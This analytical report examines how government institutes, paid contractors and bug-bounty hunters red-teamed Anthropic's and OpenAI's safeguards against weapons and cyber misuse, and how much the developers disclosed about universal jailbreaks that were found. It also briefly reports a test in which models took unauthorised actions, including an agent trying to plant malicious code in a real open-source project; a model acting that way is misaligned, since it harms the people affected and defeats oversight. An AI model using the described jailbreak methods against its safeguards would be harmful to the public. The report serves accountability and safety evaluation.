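Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports UK AISI's testing under the alignment assessment, alongside that of the research organisation Apollo Research. An alignment test examines whether the model behaves as its developer intends, for example whether it deceives people. Whether a malicious user can get past the safeguards is a separate question, and a good result on one is not evidence for the other.

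Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, reports that CAISI and UK AISI tested the model before release in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities; cyber capabilities; "ASL-3 safeguards"; and misalignment. This improves on the corresponding passage for Opus 4, because readers at least learned on launch day that the testing included safeguards. But Anthropic gave no results for any of the four areas in that passage and didn't say which institute had tested which.

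The card's other references to the institutes don't show whether either or both of them attacked the classifiers. CAISI spent at least two to three days, within a one-week window, examining whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and novel ideas for biological threats. That was a test of capabilities, and Anthropic reported what CAISI assessed but not what it concluded. UK AISI has its own section in the alignment assessment. If the institutes did attack the classifiers, they may have found nothing, a jailbreak that Anthropic fixed before release, or one that still worked at release.

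### The claim that no universal jailbreak had been found

In January 2026 Anthropic announced Constitutional Classifiers++, a new generation of its classifiers, and wrote that "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak" against it. The first generation judged a user's message and the model's answer separately, so it missed attacks whose harm was apparent only when the two were read together. One main change in the new system is a classifier that reads both together. In human red-teaming this cut successful attempts by more than half, but it also increased the compute required by half.

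Anthropic reduces the cost by running the new classifier only on exchanges that a probe flags. The probe is a classifier that uses very little compute and reads signals inside the model as it runs. The complete system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. During a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

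This may be the restructured architecture that a government jailbreak had prompted, or a continuation of it, because the weaknesses Anthropic set out to fix resemble those the institutes had found. Anthropic didn't make the connection; it attributed the discovery of the weaknesses to "additional adversarial testing" and mentioned neither institute. It mentioned only one universal jailbreak against the first generation, from a bug bounty, and left out those it had credited to government testers four months earlier. Read alone, the January post therefore made the older system's record look better than it was.

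The evidence for the claim is more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which testers made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic divided one by 198,000 to report a "detection rate" of 0.005 per thousand queries. This is the rate at which testers discovered high-risk vulnerabilities, not the share of attacks that the classifiers detect or miss. The attempts averaged about half a minute each, so many were probably automated or small changes to the previous attempt.

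Anthropic didn't say who the red-teamers were. They may have included government testers, contractors, bounty hunters or its own staff. The claim directly follows a description of the final production system, which suggests that the red-teamers attacked that version, but Anthropic didn't say which Claude model the classifiers protected. The "cumulative" hours could be a total across people or across successive versions.

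The 1,700-hour total is also limited evidence, because it doesn't show how long any one tester worked. Anthropic had reported a similar result in an early study of the first generation, in which 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that recovered most of what an unprotected model would give. But in a later public challenge on a different version, four people got answers to all eight test questions. According to Anthropic, each of them needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. If a hundred people had shared the 1,700 hours in the new tests equally, each would have had 17, about half of what the fastest successful challenger needed. Anthropic didn't publish the number of testers or how long the most persistent of them worked, and those figures would be more informative than the total.

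The new classifiers are probably stronger than the old ones. Anthropic compared several designs and found that this one had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, and it had published enough about its earlier failures to make the comparison credible. "No universal jailbreak yet discovered" is a weaker claim, since it covers only what an unidentified group of testers had found by January 2026. UK AISI published an automated attack in February 2026, and whether it undermines the claim depends on which version of the classifiers it targeted.

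### Government testers in the 2026 cards

During 2026 the most pressing risk in Anthropic's documents shifted from biology towards cyberattacks, and it became easier to confuse tests of a model's abilities with tests of its safeguards. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Restricting access also helps prevent misuse, which reduces the reliance on classifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes UK AISI's testing of the model's propensity for sabotage, which again examined the model's own behaviour rather than its safeguards.

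The safeguards became central again in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 alongside Claude Mythos 5. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cyber request, the system falls back to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic judged these classifiers effective and reported both internal and external red-teaming of the cyber safeguards. External testers can be contractors or government bodies, so the word "external" alone doesn't show that either institute took part.

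For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic reported cyber range testing by UK AISI. A cyber range is a simulated network in which testers see how far a model can carry an attack, so this tested the model's capabilities, not its safeguards. Opus 5 had the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5's allowed some work on vulnerabilities in source code. Evidence about Fable 5's defences may therefore apply to Opus 5, except for requests of that kind. Anthropic made a similar allowance in Fable 5.1 in September.

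In another UK AISI exercise, researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. The institute had deliberately switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, so the results don't show whether those safeguards would have stopped the model. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations. It also kept its latest model out of UK testing before release, according to the eWeek headline, so UK AISI could not have had any findings about that model's safeguards by launch day.

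## Contracted red teams

OpenAI and Anthropic also pay private testers to attack the safeguards that the government institutes test. They have often described this work in more detail than they have the government tests, giving hours, numbers of reports and success rates. But the developer makes many of the decisions that affect those figures, some before the test begins.

### The terms of an engagement

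The developer usually supplies the prohibited questions as well as setting the scope. The experts OpenAI hired to test ChatGPT agent could each choose a topic, but only from topics OpenAI had taken from its own analysis of how someone might make a biological weapon. A tester who thought the main danger lay elsewhere had little opportunity to show it.

The developer also decides what counts as a successful jailbreak. A jailbroken answer can be vague, wrong or useless, so developers grade answers against a rubric, which lists the points a useful answer would contain. Anthropic bases its rubrics on details that recur when a helpful-only model answers the same question. In a public contest in 2025, the pass mark for one question was four points, while the helpful-only model averaged 9.6. A higher pass mark would turn some successful attacks into failures without any change to the safeguards.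 In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a language model graded the answers. Its instructions were to check that each answer covered a minimum number of the listed topics, and to consider whether the answer used the facts in the right context and offered concrete steps.

Some testers use the product as a customer would, while others get grey-box access. Engagements can be short. FAR.AI, for example, had 40 hours to test ChatGPT agent.

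Confidentiality terms are harder to find. OpenAI described some in a November 2025 post on external testing. According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, OpenAI reviews testers' drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky information. It pays testers in money or subsidised computing, and payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. Those terms seem reasonable, but "risky information" could cover much of what a tester has to say about a way around a safeguard.

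Some developers don't name their testers. In the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), one company said it preferred not to disclose which organisations it had used. In the same survey, OpenAI said it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". The contractors' conclusions about OpenAI's products are given below in OpenAI's words.

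### Experts and FAR.AI on ChatGPT agent

To test ChatGPT agent, OpenAI recruited 16 people from its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside testers. Each had a doctorate relevant to biosafety and had worked on earlier OpenAI biosafety tests. They used a pre-release version of the website, with refusal training and early versions of the monitors in place, and tried to collect as many rubric points as possible. They submitted any conversation, or group of conversations taken together, that they thought was unsafe.

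The 16 experts made 179 submissions. They marked 110 as unsafe and 69 as safe but worth a closer look, including 25 in which the model seemed too cautious. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk, so at least 94 of those the experts considered unsafe fell below it. The experts may have been overcautious or submitted partial successes, but OpenAI published neither the threshold nor any examples that would let outsiders judge.

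OpenAI wrote that before release it had either patched each of the 16, through changes to its moderation or the product, or decided after manual review that the content was allowed. Where it decided the content was allowed, the next user can get the same answer. OpenAI didn't say how many of the 16 it patched, so it may have been nearly all of them or hardly any.

Such a ruling can be correct, because a rubric awards points for accurate facts, and enough textbook facts might add up to a high score without helping anyone make a weapon. But OpenAI designed these rubrics to match its own account of the danger, so if the content policy permitted an answer that exceeded the risk threshold, either the rubric was too broad or the policy was too permissive. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI acknowledged that its policy may conflict with experts' assessments, because experts don't fully agree on dual-use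 research, and said it erred on the side of caution. It would help to know whether the experts who made these submissions accepted the rulings.

FAR.AI tested for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some layers of the defence but not all. According to OpenAI's summary, the safeguards also relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, which could be a single point of failure if someone compromised the monitoring. This reliance is probably more important than the three vulnerabilities, because many attacks that overcome the model's refusals would have only the monitoring left to beat.

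The summary then defends the design on the grounds that a monitor that can see the model's reasoning can take the model's intent into account. OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether this was FAR.AI's view or OpenAI's reply. Overall, FAR.AI concluded that ChatGPT agent appeared to resist biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way. OpenAI did not report whether it had fixed the three vulnerabilities.

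Forty hours of testing is enough for a competent check, but not enough to show that there was little left to find. These results look reassuring beside the seven universal attacks from the government tests of the same safeguards, but UK AISI had up to eleven weeks and could read the monitors' reasoning.

OpenAI also hired a vendor to find people with scientific training outside biology, and tested whether ChatGPT agent helped them answer questions about producing two biological agents. Participants averaged 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it on questions about the first biological agent, and 37.8% and 36.9% on the second. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and found none, so a smaller benefit remains possible, particularly for the first biological agent. The participants had an hour for each quiz and were not jailbreak specialists, so the study doesn't show what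 a novice could do with someone else's working jailbreak.

### More testers for GPT-5

OpenAI commissioned more outside testing for GPT-5 and published more figures. In one exercise, doctorate holders and doctoral students tried to draw harmful material from GPT-5's reasoning model and from the older o3, then judged which had behaved more safely. They chose GPT-5 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 53% to 67%). In another, testers tried to get the highest scores they could on ten weapons-related rubrics. The two models' scores were similar, though o3 often disclosed slightly more. Both results suggest a modest improvement on o3, but they don't show whether it was enough.

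In the most informative exercise, which concerned the API, OpenAI contracted 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks over ten days. Some had long experience of attacking OpenAI's models and others knew computational biology. They shared their findings in a chat channel and reported 46 potential jailbreaks after about 380 hours of work. OpenAI judged that only three of the reports, or about one for every 127 hours of work, contained specific, actionable information for developing a biological weapon.

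OpenAI added that its monitor "would have" blocked those three. It also wrote that a prototype of the monitoring system was running during the exercise. The wording suggests that the prototype let the answers through and OpenAI checked them afterwards. If so, the experts never saw the block and couldn't try to get around it, whereas an attacker facing the finished product would see it and could try again.

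The same difficulty affects the largest test. Participants on a platform run by Gray Swan AI made 28,367 attempts against the ten rubrics and produced 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, just under 1% of attempts. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and reviewed ten examples from each. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and decided that the other two were harmless and that its rubrics had misgraded them. That is good evidence that the monitor catches most of what gets past the model. But if the 60 were a random sample, finding no real misses would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 5%, or roughly 14 of the 277 reports.

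FAR.AI spent its 80 hours on the API in one week. It found several partial vulnerabilities, a general technique that got past some of the layers, and a possible way past the whole monitoring system, though this made the answers much worse. It did not find a jailbreak that evaded every layer and kept answer quality high. UK AISI found one that evaded every layer in the same model before the same launch, so a contractor's failure to find a complete jailbreak in a week is weak evidence that none exists.

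OpenAI wrote that it was acting on "some" of the vulnerabilities FAR.AI reported, would strengthen the system after release, and had described any it had not addressed in its section on remaining risks. That section covers broad subjects, such as grey areas in the policy and the difficulty of identifying API users. It doesn't mention FAR.AI or describe a particular weakness, so readers can't tell which of FAR.AI's findings were still unaddressed when GPT-5 was released.

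### Four unnamed organisations on GPT-5.6

OpenAI gave its contractors much better access for GPT-5.6, a model family it treated as High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June and tested for more than a month. They used a version of the API that behaved like the product but also showed the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels in real time. OpenAI called this access unprecedented. A year earlier, it had described grey-box access only for UK AISI.

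The contractors combined human experts with automated methods to look for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that produced prohibited content on several test examples. OpenAI graded the results with separate rubrics for biology and cybersecurity. It then tried promising attacks on longer cyber exercises, because serious cyber misuse takes dozens or hundreds of steps and a jailbreak that works on short questions may fail partway through.

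The published result is one sentence: "All findings from this testing were mitigated before launch." OpenAI left out most of what a reader would need to interpret it:

- the names of the four organisations and how many hours they worked
- how many findings there were, and how many were universal jailbreaks
- how many concerned biology and how many concerned cybersecurity
- whether any of the four tried the attacks again after the fixes.

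Without a count, "all findings" could mean two minor problems or fifty serious ones. OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that it reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks, but did not say who does the retesting. The contractors kept their access while OpenAI was making changes, so they probably attacked some of the repaired versions. They would have had little time to test fixes for anything they reported in the last few days before launch.

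The sentence also doesn't cover attacks the contractors missed. They probably missed some, since UK AISI was still finding universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own tests of the same models.

Even if a contractor didn't want publicity, OpenAI could have given a count and a number of hours, as it had for GPT-5. Five days before the four organisations got access, OpenAI had written in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations provide additional evidence for claims about safety measures, but the sentence in the card gives outsiders very little of that evidence.

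OpenAI's public statements about its cyber contractors don't name the four organisations that tested the safeguards. In a later post, OpenAI named Irregular as one of its external cybersecurity testing partners, after a misconfigured test environment had let models reach the public internet. Those tests were hacking exercises, which measure a model's capabilities, and it is unclear whether Irregular was also one of the four.

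### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, the developer pays testers for results instead of hours. It sets a target, and anyone it accepts into the programme can try to reach it.

Anthropic has published far more results from bounties than from contracts with named firms. The early bounty results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first large test of its classifiers, but by Anthropic's count only 183 of the 405 people it invited were active. The prototype they attacked guarded a model from June 2024.

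The public contest that four people completed took place in February 2025 and asked eight questions about chemical weapons. In *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, HackerOne, the bounty platform that ran the contest, gave a fuller account than Anthropic did. Four teams shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a "borderline-universal" one, and the other two combined several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic presented the teams' average of 50 hours as evidence of how hard universal jailbreaks are to find, but at least half of the successful teams did not use one.

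The two accounts also differ on the number 339, which HackerOne reports as the number of participants and Anthropic as the number who got past the classifiers on the first question. If HackerOne is right, about 1% of participants answered every question. If Anthropic is right, the share was lower.

By May 2025 Anthropic was offering between $1,500 and $26,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many questions it worked on and how good the answers were. Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to find a top-quality universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour, though most people who try don't succeed. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) raised the maximum to $35,000 and gives participants free access to the classifiers that guard its most advanced model.

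#### What the bounties found in the newer classifiers

The best record of these bounties is *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper by Anthropic's own staff. It includes details that the company left out when it announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of its new system. The red-teaming took place through the bounty programme, and the production system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the results for that system and three earlier designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

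| Version of the classifiers | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four complete attacks on the first generation took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' estimates, and the one on the next design took 100 hours, which is an encouraging trend. Anthropic had also made the later bounties more demanding by sharing sample questions and grading rubrics with participants and by moving more of the reward to attacks that worked on every question.

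But the numbers are too small to show that the production system is stronger than the two-stage one. If every attempt had the same chance of success against either system, 198,000 attempts would have produced no more than one serious vulnerability about half the time.

People competing for up to $35,000 in the bounty made more than half a million attempts, but nobody got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. They didn't identify these experts, although they thanked UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI for testing various versions. The footnote is a reason for caution about the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of the production system, because that claim rested on the same kind of bounty. Anthropic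 left the footnote's information out of its public announcement.

The claim also depends on a strict definition of a universal jailbreak. The paper first defines one as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain, but its results reserve the term for attacks that got answers to all eight questions. The one serious vulnerability in the production system, which took 30 hours to find, got answers to at least six, so it would probably count as universal under the first definition.

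OpenAI launched a bounty for biological jailbreaks alongside ChatGPT agent, in which researchers try to complete a "ladder" of steps with a single strategy. OpenAI mentioned the bounty again in the GPT-5 card but reported no results. OpenAI's separate Safety Bug Bounty covers other problems, such as hidden text that makes an AI agent act against its user, so its results would be of little use for judging the weapons safeguards.

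### Whether paid testers go easy

The contractors who tested GPT-5 missed attacks that others found, as one would expect if the hope of another contract made testers less rigorous.

Contractors also had less time and information, which could explain the same result. The bounties help separate this explanation from the possibility that contractors went easy on developers, because a bounty hunter who goes easy earns nothing. Anthropic's bounty hunters still missed the universal jailbreaks that outside experts found in the two-stage system. Limited time, tools and skill are enough to explain most of the missed attacks, without assuming that anyone held back. Contractors have also reported unwelcome findings, such as FAR.AI's warning about a single point of failure.

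OpenAI argues that repeat engagements improve testing because returning testers know its policies and safeguards and can build on their earlier attacks. That is plausible, particularly when an engagement lasts only a week or a month. But OpenAI has already strengthened its safeguards against the methods its regular testers favour, and a newcomer might try methods those testers wouldn't.

Payment affects what bounty hunters look for. In the 2025 contest, Anthropic found that participants tended to move on to the next question as soon as an answer passed, so the results didn't show how much more they could have extracted. It later added a small bonus for more detailed answers. Anthropic also acknowledged that its programme would be less effective if universal jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere than it paid, and said it would watch for black markets. For the production system, a full $35,000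 reward for the one serious vulnerability would have come to only about $20 for each of the 1,736 hours participants spent, not counting any smaller rewards.

The terms of payment restrict what testers can say, but whether they weaken the testing is less clear. Participants in Anthropic's bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but under the March 2026 terms they need Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that the company has resolved, or to discuss the classifiers or models they tested. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. It has sole discretion over what qualifies for a reward, and it pays only for novel jailbreaks. A participant who finds that an old attack still works after a supposed fix may therefore earn nothing for reporting it, and can't tell the public without Anthropic's consent.

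## OpenAI's cyber safeguards in 2026: the institute's account and the developer's

Only the developers published detailed accounts of the government tests of 2025. In spring 2026, UK AISI published its own findings on the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, less than two weeks after OpenAI described the same test, so readers can compare the two accounts.

OpenAI's cyber safeguards are built much like its biological ones, with a fast classifier and a reasoning model that blocks answers company policy forbids. The line is harder to draw than in biology, because security professionals routinely break into systems with the owner's permission and take malware apart to understand it, and attackers can send requests that look the same. OpenAI therefore allows a good deal of this work, and reserves the most sensitive help for people who verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber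 programme.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company released its first model with the High label in cybersecurity in February 2026 and has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since. For GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, OpenAI added restrictions on large automated searches for software vulnerabilities and on chaining several exploits, except for users in the trusted programme.

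### Six hours on GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains one paragraph on UK AISI's test of the cyber safeguards. The institute's account is part of *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, a post listed on its website between entries dated 28 April and 5 May. The Decoder reported what the institute wrote about the safeguards, as did Digital Watch in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The table compares these two reports with OpenAI's words.

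| Point | OpenAI's card | The institute's post, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | "a universal jailbreak" | The same |
| Reach | "all malicious cyber queries OpenAI provided, including in multi-turn agentic settings" | The same |
| Effort | "six hours of expert red-teaming" | Six hours |
| OpenAI's response | "several updates to the safeguard stack" | Several updates |
| Check on the response | UK AISI was "unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration" | The same |
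| Reason | "a configuration issue in the version provided" | A configuration issue, which The Decoder places in "the deployed version" |

The two accounts agree on nearly everything. Digital Watch's summary of the institute's post is so close to OpenAI's paragraph that the company and the institute probably agreed on the wording, or one adapted the other's. The post is therefore a less independent check on the details than its separate publication suggests. But UK AISI did publish a specific finding against a named product under its own name, whereas in September 2025 it had only referred readers to the companies' posts.

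The one discrepancy could matter because customers may have been using misconfigured safeguards if the fault was in the product on sale. The public product may have been working as intended if the fault was in the version OpenAI gave the testers. The Decoder's wording is probably a loose paraphrase, since OpenAI referred to the version provided and Digital Watch didn't say which version had the problem.

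OpenAI's paragraph is more informative than anything the company had published about the institute's work in 2025. It includes a figure for the testers' effort, and OpenAI admits that nobody outside the company had confirmed the fix.

Six hours is hard to interpret, partly because OpenAI didn't say whether it was one person's work or a team's, or what special access the testers had. It is close to the times that UK AISI's red-team leader had given for the better biological safeguards of 2025, which suggests that OpenAI's cyber defences were not negligible. But it is also less than a full working day for an attacker with comparable skill.

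The jailbreak's reach is more worrying. It worked on requests that OpenAI itself had chosen as malicious, so the testers got more than the borderline help available to verified defenders. It also worked in agentic use, where the model carries out a long task with software tools. An attacker whose jailbreak keeps working over many turns doesn't have to find a new one for each step.

In the same post, UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. Digital Watch noted that the simulations did not yet include active defenders. The results show that the safeguards were restricting capabilities useful to attackers, but not that someone using the jailbreak on the public product could have completed the same simulation.

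#### What OpenAI claimed about the fix

OpenAI wrote that it had made several updates after the test, but it didn't describe them or say whether they had patched or mitigated the jailbreak. OpenAI presumably tried the attack itself, and may have found that the updates stopped it. The card includes no such result, though, and the institute couldn't supply one.

Configuration faults are ordinary, and a corrected version would normally let the institute test again within days. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without waiting for a second test. UK AISI still reported, in a post published at least five days after the release, that it had been unable to verify the final version. OpenAI's passage on the institute's tests of the next model family, GPT-5.6, doesn't mention the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. The institute may have completed the check privately.

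The next paragraph of the card could mislead a hurried reader. In it, OpenAI describes separate campaigns by outside red-teamers and concludes that the version it launched stopped every "verified high-severity" cyber jailbreak "from these campaigns". That claim doesn't cover UK AISI's test, or any jailbreak that OpenAI had not verified or had rated below high severity. OpenAI also says the campaigns confirmed that later configurations held up better against attack strategies that testers had used before. That would be relevant evidence if the institute's jailbreak had been among those strategies, but OpenAI didn't say whether it was.

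OpenAI reported the finding on page 42, the last page before the references. In the introduction, on page 4, it said GPT-5.5 had "our strongest set of safeguards to date". OpenAI (2026), the web page that presents the card, repeats that phrase but doesn't mention the jailbreak. The claim may well be true, since safeguards can be stronger than earlier ones and still be jailbroken by experts in six hours. But the model's own refusals hadn't clearly improved. The share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policy fell from 96.4% for GPT-5.4 to 92.8% for GPT-5.5 on difficult cyber requests drawn from real use, and barely changed on artificial requests. Any overall improvement must therefore have come mostly from the monitors, account enforcement and access rules.

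UK AISI didn't give the jailbreak much prominence either. The title of its post and the one-line summary on its website are only about capabilities.

CAISI also tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI lists that testing under the model's biological and cyber capabilities, and the safeguards part of the card has no section for it.

### New jailbreaks in every round on GPT-5.6

OpenAI made the GPT-5.6 family generally available in July. In its 9 July system card, OpenAI described several rounds in which UK AISI reported jailbreaks and the company improved the system in response. The institute had extensive grey-box access, which included seeing the classifiers' labels in real time.

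UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the card's publication. The testers often needed only hours to develop one. Some of the jailbreaks let the model complete long agentic tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public benchmarks of offensive cyber skill.

The repeated jailbreaks are more informative than any single one. If OpenAI fixed what the institute reported after each round, the testers broke a repaired system every time. Either the repairs blocked particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness, or the system had many separate weaknesses. OpenAI's next sentence, "UK AISI expects further red teaming to surface similar jailbreaks," supports the first explanation.

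OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this forecast. In its 2025 documents, it had relayed favourable judgements from the institute but no warning that its fixes would probably be incomplete.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI accepted that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and said it aimed to ensure that an attacker "would need to spend considerable time and effort to discover them". It is not clear that hours of work by specialists would meet that standard. OpenAI's best reply is that real attackers would need longer without grey-box access, but it gave no estimate of how much longer.

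OpenAI's test results are a second reason not to be too alarmed by the passage. The company reported that GPT-5.6 could find vulnerabilities and produce pieces of exploits, but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. Even a perfect jailbreak would not let an attacker get more from the model than it can do. The danger would lie mainly in attacks on less well-defended targets, which OpenAI's threat model includes, and in skilled attackers who could supply the missing steps.

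#### "Has worked to reproduce and mitigate"

OpenAI wrote that as of launch it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" reported by UK AISI. This wording does not establish whether the work succeeded. In the preceding passage, OpenAI stated that it had mitigated all findings from the four private red-teaming organisations before launch. The company may have chosen the weaker wording for UK AISI's findings because some of the institute's jailbreaks still worked, because reports were still arriving, or for no particular reason. The word "specific" also limits the claim to the attacks in the reports, which is consistent with the institute's expectation that similar ones would be found.

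OpenAI promised more testing of GPT-5.6 with UK AISI, but didn't say whether the institute had retried any of its jailbreaks on the version released on 9 July. It also didn't give the number of rounds or jailbreaks. OpenAI had published a time of six hours for GPT-5.5, but the phrase used for GPT-5.6, "within hours", could mean two or twenty. Readers therefore can't tell whether jailbreaking became harder from one model to the next, which would best show whether the safeguards were improving.

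The passage concerns only cyber misuse. OpenAI didn't say whether the institute had tested GPT-5.6's biological safeguards, so the finding shouldn't be extended to them. There is some reason to think the biological safeguards were better. On sets of deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones, though the comparison is rough because the sets may differ in difficulty. If the system misses about one in five hard cyber cases when nobody is adapting to it, experts who can see its labels in real time should be able to find the gaps.

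### How OpenAI's own attack fell to zero

OpenAI also used several automated methods to search for universal jailbreaks, and its headline result seems to contradict the institute's. The search took over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, roughly a month of computing on a thousand A100 chips.

It then measured the best universal jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Each task can take hundreds of interactions with software tools, so an attack has to keep getting past the safeguards for a long time to succeed. OpenAI reported four success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family:

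| Test on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, before further fixes | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, after further fixes | 0% |

Judging by the first two rates, the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. The safeguards therefore caused the drop from 83.0% to 10.0%, preventing about seven-eighths of the successes even before OpenAI strengthened them. This measurement is better than most in these documents because it tests the full set of defences on long tasks and separates attacks that were blocked from those that failed because they confused the model.

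But the final 0% applies to only one attack. OpenAI knew that attack in detail and had used it to decide what to strengthen, so the result mainly confirms that the fix worked against it. UK AISI was looking for attacks that the fixes didn't cover, and found some in each round, which is compatible with the 0% result.

"Best" also means the best that OpenAI's automated search had found. The institute's experts may have tried kinds of attack that the search didn't explore, and they could watch how the classifiers reacted. If they found jailbreaks in hours that the search had missed in 700,000 GPU hours, the amount of computing is a poor guide to how thoroughly OpenAI had covered the possible attacks. OpenAI didn't report whether the search had found any of the same jailbreaks.

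Timing may explain part of the difference. OpenAI had already published the figures for the automated attack in June, in its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), and reprinted them unchanged in July. It gave no dates for UK AISI's rounds, some of which may have come later.

OpenAI used CyberGym to examine promising attacks from its private testers. It could have allowed a direct comparison by publishing the same success rates for the institute's best jailbreak, before and after mitigation. Without those rates, readers have only a qualitative description of the institute's attacks, though they have a precise figure for the one OpenAI found.

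### From the preview card to the July card

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in two stages. On 26 June it made the models available to a small group of trusted partners. It had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities, and the government had asked it to begin with a limited preview. OpenAI published the preview card on 26 June and promised an updated version for the general release.

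The preview card includes the automated red-teaming results but does not describe UK AISI's safeguard tests or the private red teams' work. OpenAI wrote only that "expert humans and external testers" had looked for gaps by various methods. The private teams had been testing since 3 June. If UK AISI had finished a round of tests before the preview card was published, OpenAI already knew of at least one universal jailbreak by then. OpenAI said it would continue testing during the preview and judged the safeguards sufficient for that period, a narrower claim than saying they were ready for everyone. The omission probably created little risk, because the preview had so few users and the government knew who they all were.

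In July, when anyone could use the models, OpenAI added the passages on outside testing. It also revised the list of "most important things to know" at the front of the card, which grew from five points to six. The point about testing describes how intensive it was, gives the GPU hours and explains that OpenAI deals with jailbreaks as testers report them. The list doesn't mention that a government institute had broken the cyber safeguards in every round and expected to do so again, so a reader who stopped there wouldn't learn of it.

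The added point, second on the list, may be an indirect response to that finding. OpenAI wrote that it was taking a more conservative approach while it strengthened the system "against adaptive attacks". It also wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It acknowledged that the approach would inconvenience harmless users and gave them an easy way to retry a blocked request on a less capable model. If UK AISI's results prompted the change, the list includes OpenAI's response but omits the results that led to it.

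The tenfold increase in blocking doesn't show that the safeguards are ten times more resistant to jailbreaks, because it counts what they stop, including some legitimate activity, and a universal jailbreak succeeds by not being stopped. The monitoring system's overall score on the difficult cyber examples also did not improve between the two cards (81.6% in June and 80.6% in July), although its score for recognising harmful requests, as opposed to harmful answers, rose from 71.6% to 74.9%. The more conservative settings may affect parts of the system that this test doesn't measure, or OpenAI may already have introduced them by June.

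UK AISI had not published a separate post on GPT-5.6's safeguards by 17 November, judging by the titles on its website. The titles are not conclusive evidence, because the title of its GPT-5.5 post didn't mention safeguards either. Unless the institute described these tests in another post, OpenAI's card is the only public account of them. The public therefore learned of the most critical published assessment of OpenAI's cyber safeguards by a government tester from OpenAI.

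### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's experts watched it develop a working attack on a widely used browser. For GPT-5.6, there was the reassurance that even a jailbroken model couldn't attack a hardened target by itself, but that reassurance is much weaker for Astra. A reliable jailbreak of Astra would be far more useful to an attacker, so the results of outside safeguard tests matter more.

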